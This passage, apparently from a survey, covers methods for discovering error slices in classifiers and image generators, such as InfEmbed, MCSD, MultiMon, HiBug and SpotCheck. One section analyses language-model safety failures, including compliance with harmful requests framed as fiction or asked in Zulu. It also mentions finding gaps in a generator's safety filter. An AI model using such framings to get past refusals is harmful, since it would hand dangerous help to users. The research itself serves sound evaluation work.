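Every test image therefore has a list of influences, one per training image, and InfEmbed treats two errors as having the same cause if their lists are similar. Because the full lists are as long as the training set, InfEmbed compresses them into "influence embeddings", usually of 100 numbers, and clusters these with k-means. Wang and colleagues prove that test images with similar influence embeddings also have similar lists.

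A simplified case shows what ends up together. If only the classifier's last layer counts and the curvature is ignored, the similarity of two images is

$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,(x\cdot x')$$

where $y$ is the correct answer written as zeros and ones, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $x$ the image's last-layer numbers. The second factor measures whether the classifier represents the images similarly. The first compares their errors. Take a photo of a car to which a detector gives a 20% chance of being a car, so that $y-p=(0.8,-0.8)$. Its first factor is:

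- 1.44 with another missed car, which the detector gave 10%;
- 0.16 with a car that it recognized with 90% confidence;
- −1.28 with a false alarm, a photo of something else that it gave an 80% chance of being a car.

InfEmbed therefore tends to group misses with other misses and separate them from false alarms. This follows from its definition of a coherent slice, whereas Domino does it with the exponent $\gamma$, which users have to tune.

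The definition can group images that seem unrelated. In a large photo collection, InfEmbed returned a slice made up mostly of vine snakes and analog clocks. Wang and colleagues explain a slice by looking at its "opponents", the training images that most increase the loss on it. All the opponents they show for this slice contain a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. A method that groups pictures by subject would be unlikely to put snakes and clocks together, but a user who saw only the slice might not see what its images have in common. The opponents are also only indirect evidence of what caused the errors, because Wang and colleagues, for simplicity, chose them from the test images, which the classifier had never trained on.

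An experiment on classifying hand X-rays into five age groups gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues added an artificial signal (a tag, a stripe or a blur) to every training image of one group, but not to the test images. InfEmbed found the resulting errors on that group, and about 80% of the opponents were training images with the signal. Training images from a group normally help a classifier recognize that group, so the harmful influence of these images suggests that the signal caused the errors.

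Wang and colleagues also tried InfEmbed on text, with a model that sorts news stories into four topics. One slice held 45 business stories, all of which the model classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another held 139 stories that the model mostly classified as business, though the dataset labeled nearly all of them science and technology. Many were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong. In both cases, a person had to read the stories and guess the cause, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

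The larger problem is that influence functions may not identify causes correctly. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), by Koh and Liang, brought the technique to deep learning, added a correction for a network that had not converged, and reported that the estimates were still meaningful. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that estimates were fairly accurate only in small networks and often wrong in very deep ones such as ResNet-50, the type used in the X-ray experiment.

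In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to check that the models learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions would pick out the same sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. The paper also cites earlier work in which surface features largely drove the influence scores, and another study in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Clusters based on influence could therefore partly reflect wording.

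InfEmbed also needs the training data and the model's gradients, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial language model.

### Density in a neighbor graph

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines coherence by how densely the members of a slice connect to one another. It starts from the common assumption that data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the embedding space. For example, if someone photographs one street every few minutes from noon to midnight, each photo resembles the next, but the first and last look very different. The photos are spread out in the embedding space, so their variance is high, but a chain of close neighbors connects them.

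To capture this, Yu and colleagues link each example to its $k$ nearest neighbors in the embedding. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if example $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is

$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

This is the average number of links from a member to other members. In practice $k$ is 10. A small example has five images on a line, each linked to its two nearest neighbors.

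| Image | Position | Links to | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 1 |
| B | 1 | A, C | 1 |
| C | 3 | A, B | 1 |
| D | 10 | C, E | 2 |
| E | 12 | C, D | 1.5 |

The slice {A, B, C} contains all six of its members' links, so its compactness is 6/3 = 2. Both of C's links lead outside the slice {C, D, E}, so that slice contains four links and scores 4/3 ≈ 1.33. The slice {A, B, D} contains only the two links between A and B and scores 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

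In the toy graph, all five images together also score 2, as high as the best slice, because no link can leave the full dataset. Compactness is therefore only useful for comparing slices of the same size. Moving D and E to positions 1,000 and 1,002 would not change any score, since their two nearest neighbors would stay the same. Compactness depends only on the order of the distances, so even an extreme outlier has $k$ neighbors.

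Yu and colleagues turn the measure into an algorithm, MCSD, that searches for high loss and high compactness at once. Each of the $n$ examples gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and MCSD solves

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\lambda$ sets the importance of coherence, and $\alpha$ caps the slice's share of the data. The examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, MCSD removes these examples and searches again.

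In the toy graph, {C, D, E} has a total loss of 4.5 and four links, so it scores $4.5+4\lambda$, while {A, B, C} scores $3+6\lambda$. {C, D, E} scores higher when $\lambda=0.5$ (6.5 to 6), but {A, B, C} scores higher when $\lambda=1$ (9 to 8.5), even though the model does better on that group.

The settings matter just as much on real images. A classifier that detects blond hair was 76.4% accurate on all blond faces. On the slice that MCSD returned, it was 18.1% accurate with $\lambda=0.8$ and 45.1% accurate with $\lambda=3$. Raising the size cap from 1% to 30% of the data raised accuracy on the slice from 19.2% to 67.7%. Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by taking the most compact slice whose accuracy is at least 15 points below the overall accuracy, but they set the size cap from experience.

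They test the compactness measure on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labeled attributes. A narrower group, such as blond women, should be more coherent than a broader group that contains it, such as all blond people. Compactness always rose when they narrowed a group, for example from 0.07 for all portraits to 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. The compactness values are so low because they averaged over random samples of 150 portraits per group to keep the sizes equal. Variance should have fallen each time, but it sometimes rose, as it did from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men.

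A random half of a group would score about as compact as the whole group in samples of equal size, so the rise in compactness shows that people with the same hair color and sex tend to be neighbors in the embedding. But the check assumes that narrower groups are always more coherent. Blond men may look more varied than blond people in general, most of whom in this collection are women. If so, variance was measuring the spread correctly.

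Yu and colleagues also support their approach with t-SNE maps, which show much clearer clusters than maps based on straight-line distance. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw clear clusters from weakly clustered data, which undercuts that argument. The results on planted slices are better support, because compactness ranked four methods there almost exactly as measures based on the known answers did.

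Defining slices by density has other weaknesses. A chain of neighbors can drift from one subject to another, as the street photos drift from day to night, and a person might prefer to split it. The links also depend on an outside embedding, CLIP for images and BERT for text. A feature the embedding doesn't capture can't link examples, even if it explains why the model fails.

### Concepts that the model itself uses

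CB-SLICE, published by Konforti and colleagues in May 2026, works on concept bottleneck models. In these models, a concept encoder estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present in an image, such as "medium size" or "lake" for a picture of a bird. A label predictor then determines the class from those probabilities alone. Researchers can overwrite a concept's value and see how the predicted class changes.

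CB-SLICE first uses this to find the concepts that matter most for the errors. For concept $i$ with predicted probability $\hat c_i$, it computes

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's original prediction, $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are its predictions with the concept forced off or on, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8 and the model is 90% sure that it sees a waterbird. Forcing the concept off lowers this to 30%, and forcing it on raises it to 95%. The two divergences are 1.03 and 0.02, so the score is $0.2\times1.03+0.8\times0.02\approx0.22$. A concept that never affects the answer scores 0. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the top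 concepts.

Next, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by their values on these concepts, using a Gaussian mixture model with two added terms. One term favors slices whose members share the concepts actually present, and the other favors slices whose members share the concepts the encoder predicted. Finally, it overwrites each concept again to find which ones most change an image's membership in the slice, and uses those concepts as the slice's description.

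One slice contained landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds. The encoder had wrongly labeled them "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that label in the data are waterbirds. The lake in the background contributed but did not fully explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of all landbirds on water. A caption such as "landbirds on water" would have missed the role of size.

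A model can also identify the concepts correctly and still give the wrong final answer. In a task that asked for the sum of two handwritten digits, Konforti and colleagues colored 90% of the (1,1) training pairs red. The model often failed on uncolored (1,1) pairs, even though it recognized both digits, because it had rarely seen them in training. In another slice, it misread the right-hand digit 3 as a 2. More examples of uncolored (1,1) pairs might fix the first problem, while the second calls for more varied examples of the digit 3.

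The definition depends on a complete and accurate list of concepts. If size is not on the list, CB-SLICE can't find errors caused by size. Developers also have to train a concept bottleneck model or build one on top of an existing network, and the explanation then applies to that model. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so the slices alone can't show how often the model fails across a whole group.

### Topic, wording or cause

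Someone sorting a language model's safety failures faces a similar choice. Suppose a model should have refused an English request for a thriller scene in which a chemist explains how to make a poison, but it complied. Three other failures could each belong with this one:

- A direct question about the same poison shares its topic.
- A request for a thriller scene in which a burglar explains how to disable an alarm shares its wording, in the broad sense of how the user framed the request.
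- A direct question in Zulu about disabling alarms shares neither, but it may share a cause. The model's refusal training may have consisted almost entirely of direct questions in English.

The first pair would help a developer decide which policy area needs attention. The second is a reason to test other harmful requests framed as fiction. The third points to a gap in the training data that the other two would not reveal.

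In maps and neighbor graphs, the embedding determines which texts count as similar. An approach like PlaneSpot's or MCSD's will tend to group texts by topic if the embedding places texts about poison close together regardless of format, and by wording if the embedding mainly reflects style. A concept list could include both "mentions a poison" and "asks for fiction", but ordinary chatbots don't use such a list to decide how to respond, so matching a prompt to these concepts would describe the prompt without showing why the model complied.

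Grouping failures by topic alone can hide those related to wording. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) warns that a model that refuses every harmful prompt in a test may still comply with rephrased versions. It introduces a method for finding causes by tracing gaps in refusal behavior to badly calibrated pairs of training examples. Developers could use the results to decide which training data to correct. But influence functions can only identify examples that were in the training set, so they can't detect that an example is missing, such as a refusal in Zulu.

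A person can also make the choice directly. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person says whether examples belong to an error slice, and the algorithm uses those answers to find the rest. The experiments cover toxicity classification, where a model labels text that someone else wrote. For the thriller scene, a reviewer who accepts the other thriller and rejects the direct question about poison has chosen to group by wording rather than topic.

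## Failure mining with language models: MultiMon and later systems

A reviewer who groups failures by hand reads them and looks for what they have in common. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models for much of this reading. The models can name a pattern, write new examples of it and suggest other patterns to look for. Methods such as Domino instead group examples by their embeddings first, then find words to describe the groups. Researchers have tested the newer systems on image classifiers, object detectors, image generators and robots, so the evidence is about vision, even where the inputs are sentences.

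### How MultiMon finds failures without labels

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, introduced MultiMon, which looks for weaknesses in image generators. Many generators of the time passed the user's prompt through CLIP's text encoder and generated an image from the resulting embedding. If two prompts have almost the same embedding, the generator will probably produce almost the same image for both. If the prompts also mean different things, at least one of the images must be wrong. Tong and colleagues call this "erroneous agreement", and detecting it doesn't require a correct image for comparison.

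MultiMon starts with a large collection of sentences and compares every possible pair. To check that two sentences differ in meaning, it uses a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa. Let $c(x)$ be CLIP's embedding of sentence $x$ and $r(x)$ the second encoder's. MultiMon keeps the pairs for which

$$\cos\big(r(x),r(x')\big)<0.7$$

and ranks them by $\cos(c(x),c(x'))$, where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Suppose "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" score 0.95 under CLIP and 0.65 under DistilRoBERTa. MultiMon keeps them. "A nice house" and "a lovely house" might score 0.97 and 0.90, and MultiMon drops them because they mean much the same thing. Comparing embeddings is cheap, whereas some of the generators took over a minute per output.

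MultiMon found 2.1 million suspicious pairs in a collection of 616,767 image captions. It gives GPT-4 the top 150, about as many as fit in one prompt, and prompts it to describe the kinds of mistake they reveal. GPT-4 then writes new pairs that fit each description, which tests the description on sentences that were not used to produce it. Most slice discovery methods do not test their descriptions this way.

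GPT-4 named 14 patterns from the captions and a second collection of sentences, while Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. CLIP's confusion of past, present and future was found only with the captions, and its trouble with numbers only with the other collection. GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs for each pattern, and MultiMon counted a pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88.

| Pattern | Example of a new pair | Success rate |
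|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | A bowl with many apples / with few apples | 98.7% |
| Swapped roles | A man teaching a woman / a woman teaching a man | 91.5% |
| Position | A cat on top of a car / underneath a car | 89.6% |
| Number | A man juggling three balls / five balls | 72.0% |
| Action or state | A car driving down the road / parked beside it | 41.5% |

### Checking the patterns

The success rate relies on CLIP, the model under test. A high rate means that GPT-4 can use the description to write more pairs of sentences that CLIP encodes alike, but it doesn't show that a generator draws the wrong picture. The rate also doesn't measure whether the sentences in a pair differ in meaning. The pattern "near synonyms" had a success rate of 65.9%, and CLIP may have been right to treat some of those pairs alike.

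The rate also depends on which model writes the pairs. Given the same description of quantifier errors, GPT-4 succeeded 98.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 never did. For homonyms, words with more than one meaning, GPT-4 succeeded 1.2% of the time and Claude 51.1%. A low rate can therefore mean that the pattern is false or that the model wrote poor examples.

Tong and colleagues used human labeling as an independent check on 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that gave GPT-4 random pairs of captions instead of mined ones. For each pair, one of four image generators produced a picture from each prompt. Two members of the team looked at each picture beside the two prompts and chose the prompt they thought had produced it, or neither, without knowing which system the pair came from. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's.

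Part of this gap may arise because the prompts in MultiMon's pairs are more alike than those in the baseline's. One of MultiMon's pairs contrasts a couple getting married with a couple about to get married, and a labeler could mistake a good picture of one for the other. The baseline's pairs, such as a woman painting a landscape and a landscape painting on a wall, could be easier to tell apart. The labelers judged that about 9% of MultiMon's pairs described the same picture, so this problem probably explains only a small part of the 60-point gap.

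### Discovery or recall

GPT-4's training data probably included research on CLIP's weaknesses. GPT-4 could have based its list on that research instead of the 150 pairs, and the result might have looked just as convincing. To check, Tong and colleagues repeated the request without the mined examples. This time GPT-4 listed only two of the 14 patterns, homonyms and "subtle differences", and new pairs based on its descriptions succeeded 29.3% of the time on average.

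The comparison without examples is the most useful experiment in the paper for anyone who wants a language model to categorize failures, because only it shows that the mined sentences contributed most of the list. The labeling study shows that the patterns are real, but the model could also have listed real weaknesses from memory. The count may exaggerate the sentences' contribution somewhat, because the 14 patterns pool answers from repeated queries on two collections.

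Some of the patterns were already known. Earlier researchers had shown that CLIP often ignores word order and that BERT, another text encoder, handles negation badly. MultiMon found both weaknesses without being told to look for them. Repeating the experiment with a current model would require a different target, because the 14 patterns have been public since 2023.

In a short additional test, the patterns also helped Tong and colleagues find gaps in a commercial image generator's safety filter.

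MultiMon misses any failure that doesn't make two different inputs look alike. If a generator drew every bicycle with three wheels, no pair of prompts would reveal it. MultiMon also misses distinctions that DistilRoBERTa doesn't encode and those that no two sentences in the collection express.

### Tags first, slices second

MultiMon lets GPT-4 describe a failure in any terms. In *HiBug*, Chen, Li and Xu instead fix the vocabulary before looking at the errors. They ask ChatGPT for attributes relevant to a task, such as hair color and age for photos of faces. BLIP, a model that connects images and text, then gives every photo a value for each attribute. HiBug groups photos with the same values and reports the groups on which the classifier does badly. Because the photos are now rows in a table, each slice is described by its attribute values, as in Slice Finder.

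HiBug did well on classifiers with planted slices. In 457 cases, the classifier's predictions closely followed an irrelevant feature, such as a person's sex. HiBug identified the right attribute in 84.9% of them and the exact value in 72.6%. But it can't find a slice that depends on an attribute unless ChatGPT proposes that attribute or a user adds it.

Chen and colleagues also tested the slices on new photos, with mixed results. They selected slices on which a classifier that recognizes ten kinds of object was at least 20 points less accurate than it was overall. On new photos with the same tags, it was 77.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% on new photos from all slices, a gap of about 10 points. The gap also shrank to about 10 points for a classifier that detects lipstick, but it stayed at 24 points for one that identifies retail products. Some shrinkage is expected when a method picks the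 worst of many small groups, because some of those groups scored badly by chance.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) named this approach "tag-then-slice", in contrast to Domino's "slice-then-tag" approach. HiBug2 prompts for attributes of the background and the whole image as well as the main object. It also prompts a language model to describe how pairs of images differ.

More attributes mean many more combinations. Twenty attributes with five values each give 142,500 combinations of three and about 3 million combinations of four. HiBug2 prunes its search much as SliceLine does, by skipping every longer combination that builds on a group with fewer than ten images. With four attributes, this made the search 510 times faster than checking every combination.

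On photos of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for the small classifier ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. One slice consisted of white teddy bears holding nothing, which ResNet18 confused with polar bears. One photo can belong to many slices, so the totals don't count separate problems. Some slices are probably also due to chance. HiBug2 requires a slice's accuracy to be at least 20 percentage points below the overall figure, and a classifier that gets 78% of images right would fall that short on about 5% of random groups of ten. Unlike Slice Finder, HiBug2 uses a fixed cutoff and doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests.

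Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags barely change a slice's average accuracy. That is reasonable if the tagging errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, but some photos, such as blurry ones, may be hard for both the tagging model and the classifier.

The slices were still useful for choosing training data. Adding 500 images from the worst slices raised ResNet18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while 500 random images raised it to 81.7%.

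### Searching with a person

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, which relies on a person to refine the description. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from a collection of 5 billion. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the next search favors pictures that resemble the failures. If this turns up stop signs partly covered in snow, the user can rename the topic and search again. GPT-3 suggests further topics based on those that have already produced many failures.

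Forty people with training in machine learning tried the full tool and a version that only searched for the words they typed. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of them found at least two distinct problems with the full tool, compared with one using the simpler version.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on two image classifiers. To estimate the failure rate for the whole group that each description covers, they collected 50 new pictures that fit the description and measured how often the classifier failed on them.

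| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision users | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, with captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, with captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Only the name of the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |

Domino's figures exclude captions that made no sense or missed the target class. These made up 61.6% of the captions from templates and 33.3% of those from the captioning model. One caption that made sense described a woman sitting on a chair with a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new pictures that matched it.

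The comparison favors AdaVision in some ways. Its users had searched the same collection that the new pictures came from, although Gao and colleagues excluded pictures the users had already seen. Domino had only a standard test set, on which strong classifiers make few errors. Even on the groups that AdaVision's topics describe, ViT-H/14 is usually right.

Later tools combine automatic grouping with this kind of search. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters an object detector's errors and uses GPT-3.5 to question a second model about what the pictures show. Users can then correct the resulting explanations or test a description of their own.

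### Testing a sentence against the errors

Tags work poorly when a failure depends on how things relate to each other. For example, a detector may miss bicycles that are partly hidden by a person, but the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" leave out the person. *GH-ESD* uses whole sentences instead. A language model proposes some sentences from general knowledge of the task and others from descriptions of a sample of the images. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then checks each sentence against individual objects in the images.

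The vision-language model answers yes or no, and the method turns its preference into a score:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

$z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 2 higher than $z_{\text{no}}$, $c$ is about 0.88. *GH-ESD* sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a line relating errors to scores in each stretch of the list, and keeps a sentence if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

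A slope of 0.2 is a low bar, because it means the error rate rises by only 10 percentage points as the score goes from 0.5 to 1, and choosing the steepest stretch makes it easier to pass by chance. The paper also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which remained stable after correction for the number of sentences. It did about as well as the slope test, so the results don't seem to depend on the low bar.

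The researchers built a benchmark in which experts defined 21 kinds of error for object detectors and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to descriptions. They measured precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked members that belong to the true slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 scored 0.63. The systems differed more in the length of their output, with GH-ESD producing 102 sentences and HiBug2 producing 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model judged 74% of the sentences relevant to a true slice, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. The sentences covered 90% of the true slices, compared with 71% for the tags.

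Sentences based only on general knowledge scored 0.62, while those based only on the images scored 0.21, which contrasts with MultiMon's experiment on recall. The language model's prior knowledge therefore contributed more than the images. This makes sense for object detection, where darkness and partly hidden objects are familiar problems. The experts who defined the true slices probably drew on similar knowledge, so the benchmark may reward familiar answers more than a search for unknown failures would.

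### Generating the test cases

All of these methods except MultiMon and AdaVision depend on a labeled dataset, and even MultiMon needs a collection of sentences that happens to contain the right pairs. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds prompts for image generators from a list of 758 things and 437 attributes. It tests each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two. It generates 25 pictures per prompt and has a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about them. A prompt counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt.

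If a generator can't draw a screwdriver, FailureAtlas doesn't test red or wooden screwdrivers. This keeps the search manageable and identifies the simplest prompt that fails. A small model also learns from the results so far to predict which prompts to try next, and this roughly doubled how fast FailureAtlas found failures.

The search found 247,430 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 in the newer SDXL Turbo. The newer model has more because it passed more of the simple prompts, which led the search to test more complicated ones. The failure rate on single things is a better comparison, at 21.3% for the older model and 12.0% for the newer one.

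The vision-language model agreed with people on about 96% of questions about things, but only about 85% of those about attributes. Its mistakes could put many prompts near the 80% cutoff on the wrong side of it. The search also takes a lot of computation, requiring about 11 million images for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its output is a list that nobody could read, so a developer would still need something like MultiMon's naming step to find the patterns in it.

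FailureAtlas and MultiMon also cover different failures. FailureAtlas can find that a generator draws paper airplanes when asked for paper helicopters, which MultiMon would find only if its sentences included a suitable pair. But each FailureAtlas prompt describes one kind of thing, so FailureAtlas cannot find that a generator confuses a man teaching a woman with a woman teaching a man.

### Sorting failures from logs

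*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) studies failures that occurred in deployment rather than in designed tests. It starts with video of robots and cars around the moment something went wrong. A vision-language model writes an explanation of each failure. A language model then sorts the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one taxonomy.

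They tested this on 100 simulated kitchen-robot failures that experts had already sorted into eight types. The merged taxonomy covered all eight, compared with an average of 90% for a single attempt. BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters text by its embeddings, covered 62.5%. It grouped explanations that shared words such as "water" and "mug", although the robot had failed for different reasons. The individual explanations were less reliable, matching the experts' account in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of those on a real robot. A taxonomy can therefore have the right categories even when many of the explanations behind it are wrong.

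For dashcam videos of crashes, the categories closely resembled an existing US government typology. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the method recovers meaningful categories from raw video. But the language model may already have known standard crash categories. Asking it to list crash categories without the videos, as in MultiMon's experiment, would show how much the videos contributed.

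A test on an indoor robot gives firmer evidence that the categories were useful. The robot often collided with thin objects and blank walls. After the researchers collected extra training data in places with those features, the share of failed runs fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same amount of data evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%.

The logs contain only failures, so a category's size shows how common it is among crashes, not how risky the situation is. Thin objects could account for many collisions because the building is full of them. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that no single taxonomy is correct, since sorting the same logs differently could reveal other patterns.

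## Experiments with deliberately planted failures

To grade a slice discovery method, researchers need to know which error slices it should have found. Nobody has that list for an ordinary classifier, and Plumb and colleagues point out that it isn't realistic to check the classifier on every group of photos a person could describe. Without the list, researchers can't count the error slices a method missed. They can't count its false discoveries either, because a group that matches no known problem could still be a real error slice that nobody had noticed.

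One solution is to plant the error slices. Researchers train a classifier to fail on groups they choose, then run a slice discovery method that has no information about those groups. Almost all of these experiments use images.

### Three ways to make a classifier fail

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 planted-slice problems: 984 with photos, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. They surveyed published failures of real models and imitated three common causes:

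- Rare slices: a subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class in the training data.
- Correlation slices: the label tends to occur together with an irrelevant attribute, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Noisy-label slices: between 1% and 30% of the training labels in a subclass are wrong.

If half of 1,000 portraits show a necktie, half show eyeglasses, and the correlation between the two is 0.8, then 450 people wear both, 450 wear neither, 50 wear only a tie and 50 wear only glasses. A necktie classifier that looked only for glasses would be right 90% of the time. It would be wrong about the 100 people who wear only one of the two, and they make up the planted slice.

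Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a real classifier on 30,000 portraits with this correlation. It correctly classified 99.1% of the people without ties, but only about half of those without ties who wore glasses. Domino returned a slice whose ten top-ranked members all wore glasses but no tie, so its precision-at-10 was 100%.

A trained classifier may also have error slices that nobody planted, and the evaluation doesn't credit a method for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random. For photos, a simulated classifier is right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% of the time elsewhere. Its other errors follow no pattern, so the planted slice is probably the only one to find. However, the simulated errors are less realistic because they don't come from anything a network learned.

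### What Domino found

Domino, the best method in the comparison, found only 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

For photos, Eyuboglu and colleagues also checked the captions. The top-ranked phrase, out of thousands, was the planted slice's exact name or a synonym in 41.0% of the problems with correlation slices, 39.0% of those with noisy labels and 34.7% of those with rare slices. The right name was in the top ten in 55.4%, 48.7% and 57.4%, respectively. A user who reads ten captions per slice would therefore see the right one about half the time, but would still have to recognize it.

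To test the grouping step alone, the researchers gave CLIP embeddings to Domino and four other methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in photos, Domino's average precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. On correlation slices, a much simpler baseline beat Domino by grouping images by their cell in the confusion matrix, without using their content.

The necktie example shows why this works. If the classifier relies only on glasses, every false positive is a person with glasses and no tie, so the false positives already make up half of the planted slice. Correlation slices account for 706 of the 1,235 problems, or 57%, so an overall score on this collection partly measures performance on a task that may not need a slice discovery method. The baseline wouldn't help much with a classifier whose false positives had several causes, because it would put them all in one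 group.

The results on embeddings are also mixed. With simulated classifiers, average precision-at-10 on photos was 0.57 with CLIP, 9 points higher than with BiT, a large network trained on images without captions. Embeddings trained on medical reports also scored higher, at 0.765 against 0.695 for X-rays and 0.697 against 0.532 for brain recordings. But with trained classifiers on photos, CLIP and BiT did equally well. Both beat the classifier's own last layer by nearly 15 points, though by much less on correlation slices. A good general-purpose embedding may be enough to find slices in photos, and captions may matter only for naming them.

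Precision-at-10 also leaves out two things a user would care about. The evaluation compares each planted slice with the best match among all the groups a method returns, so the other groups don't lower the score, however misleading they are. The score also doesn't measure how much of the planted slice a method covers. Plumb and colleagues give examples from Domino's published results, in which the planted slices were people with glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people, but Domino returned men with glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. All of these images belong to the planted slices, yet a user could wrongly conclude that the classifier has a problem with gender.

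Measuring coverage is harder because a returned slice may contain only part of a true slice, or parts of several. *GH-ESD* notes that the measured coverage then depends on the rule for matching returned slices to true ones, and that earlier work mainly reports precision for this reason.

### Counting misses and false discoveries

SpotCheck, a benchmark by Plumb and colleagues, uses computer-drawn images so that every error slice is known. The classifier predicts whether an image contains a square. The image may also contain rectangles, circles or text, and the objects vary in size, color and texture. Six to eight attributes vary in each dataset. Each planted slice, such as orange striped squares with text on a speckled background, is defined by the values of five to seven of them. Most attributes have two equally likely values, so adding an attribute to the definition roughly halves the slice.

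Plumb and colleagues plant a slice by mislabeling every training image in it. They then test the classifier on correctly labeled images, requiring it to be about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them. This leaves little room for an unknown error slice.

The same set of errors can be correctly divided into slices in more than one way. Suppose a classifier fails on every square that is orange, striped or both. "Orange squares" and "blue striped squares" describe these errors exactly, but so do "striped squares" and "solid orange squares". A method that returned the second pair would get no credit if the answer key contained the first. SpotCheck avoids this problem by requiring any two planted slices to differ on at least two attributes, but real failures may not meet that requirement.

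SpotCheck counts a returned group as belonging to a true slice if at least 80% of the group's members come from that slice. It counts a true slice as discovered if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. A method's discovery rate is the share of true slices it discovers, and its false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true slice.

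Suppose a classifier has two error slices, 100 photos of zebras and 50 photos of elephants with people, and a method returns four groups:

| Returned group | Size | Zebras | Elephants with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 2 | 1 |

Groups 1 and 2 belong to the zebra slice and together cover 85% of it, so the method has discovered the slice. Counting them together is fair to a method that separates zebras with people from zebras without people, because a user could combine the two groups. Only half of group 3 is elephants with people, so it doesn't count. The discovery rate is 1 out of 2, and the false discovery rate is 2 out of 4. If both thresholds were 50%, group 3 would count too, and the rates would be 2 out of 2 and 1 out of 4.

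On 100 classifiers with one to three planted slices each, PlaneSpot did best:

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

Users would probably see higher false discovery rates than those reported. Each method could return ten groups, but Plumb and colleagues counted only the top-ranked ones needed to reach the method's discovery rate, and a user wouldn't know where in the list to stop reading. The reported rates also exclude classifiers for which a method discovered nothing.

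Wang and colleagues later tested InfEmbed, their method based on influence functions, on a version of SpotCheck with fewer attributes. InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 against 0.85) but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 against 0.07). They report an uncertainty of 0.62 on the 0.15, so the difference in false discovery rates means little.

### From drawn shapes to photographs

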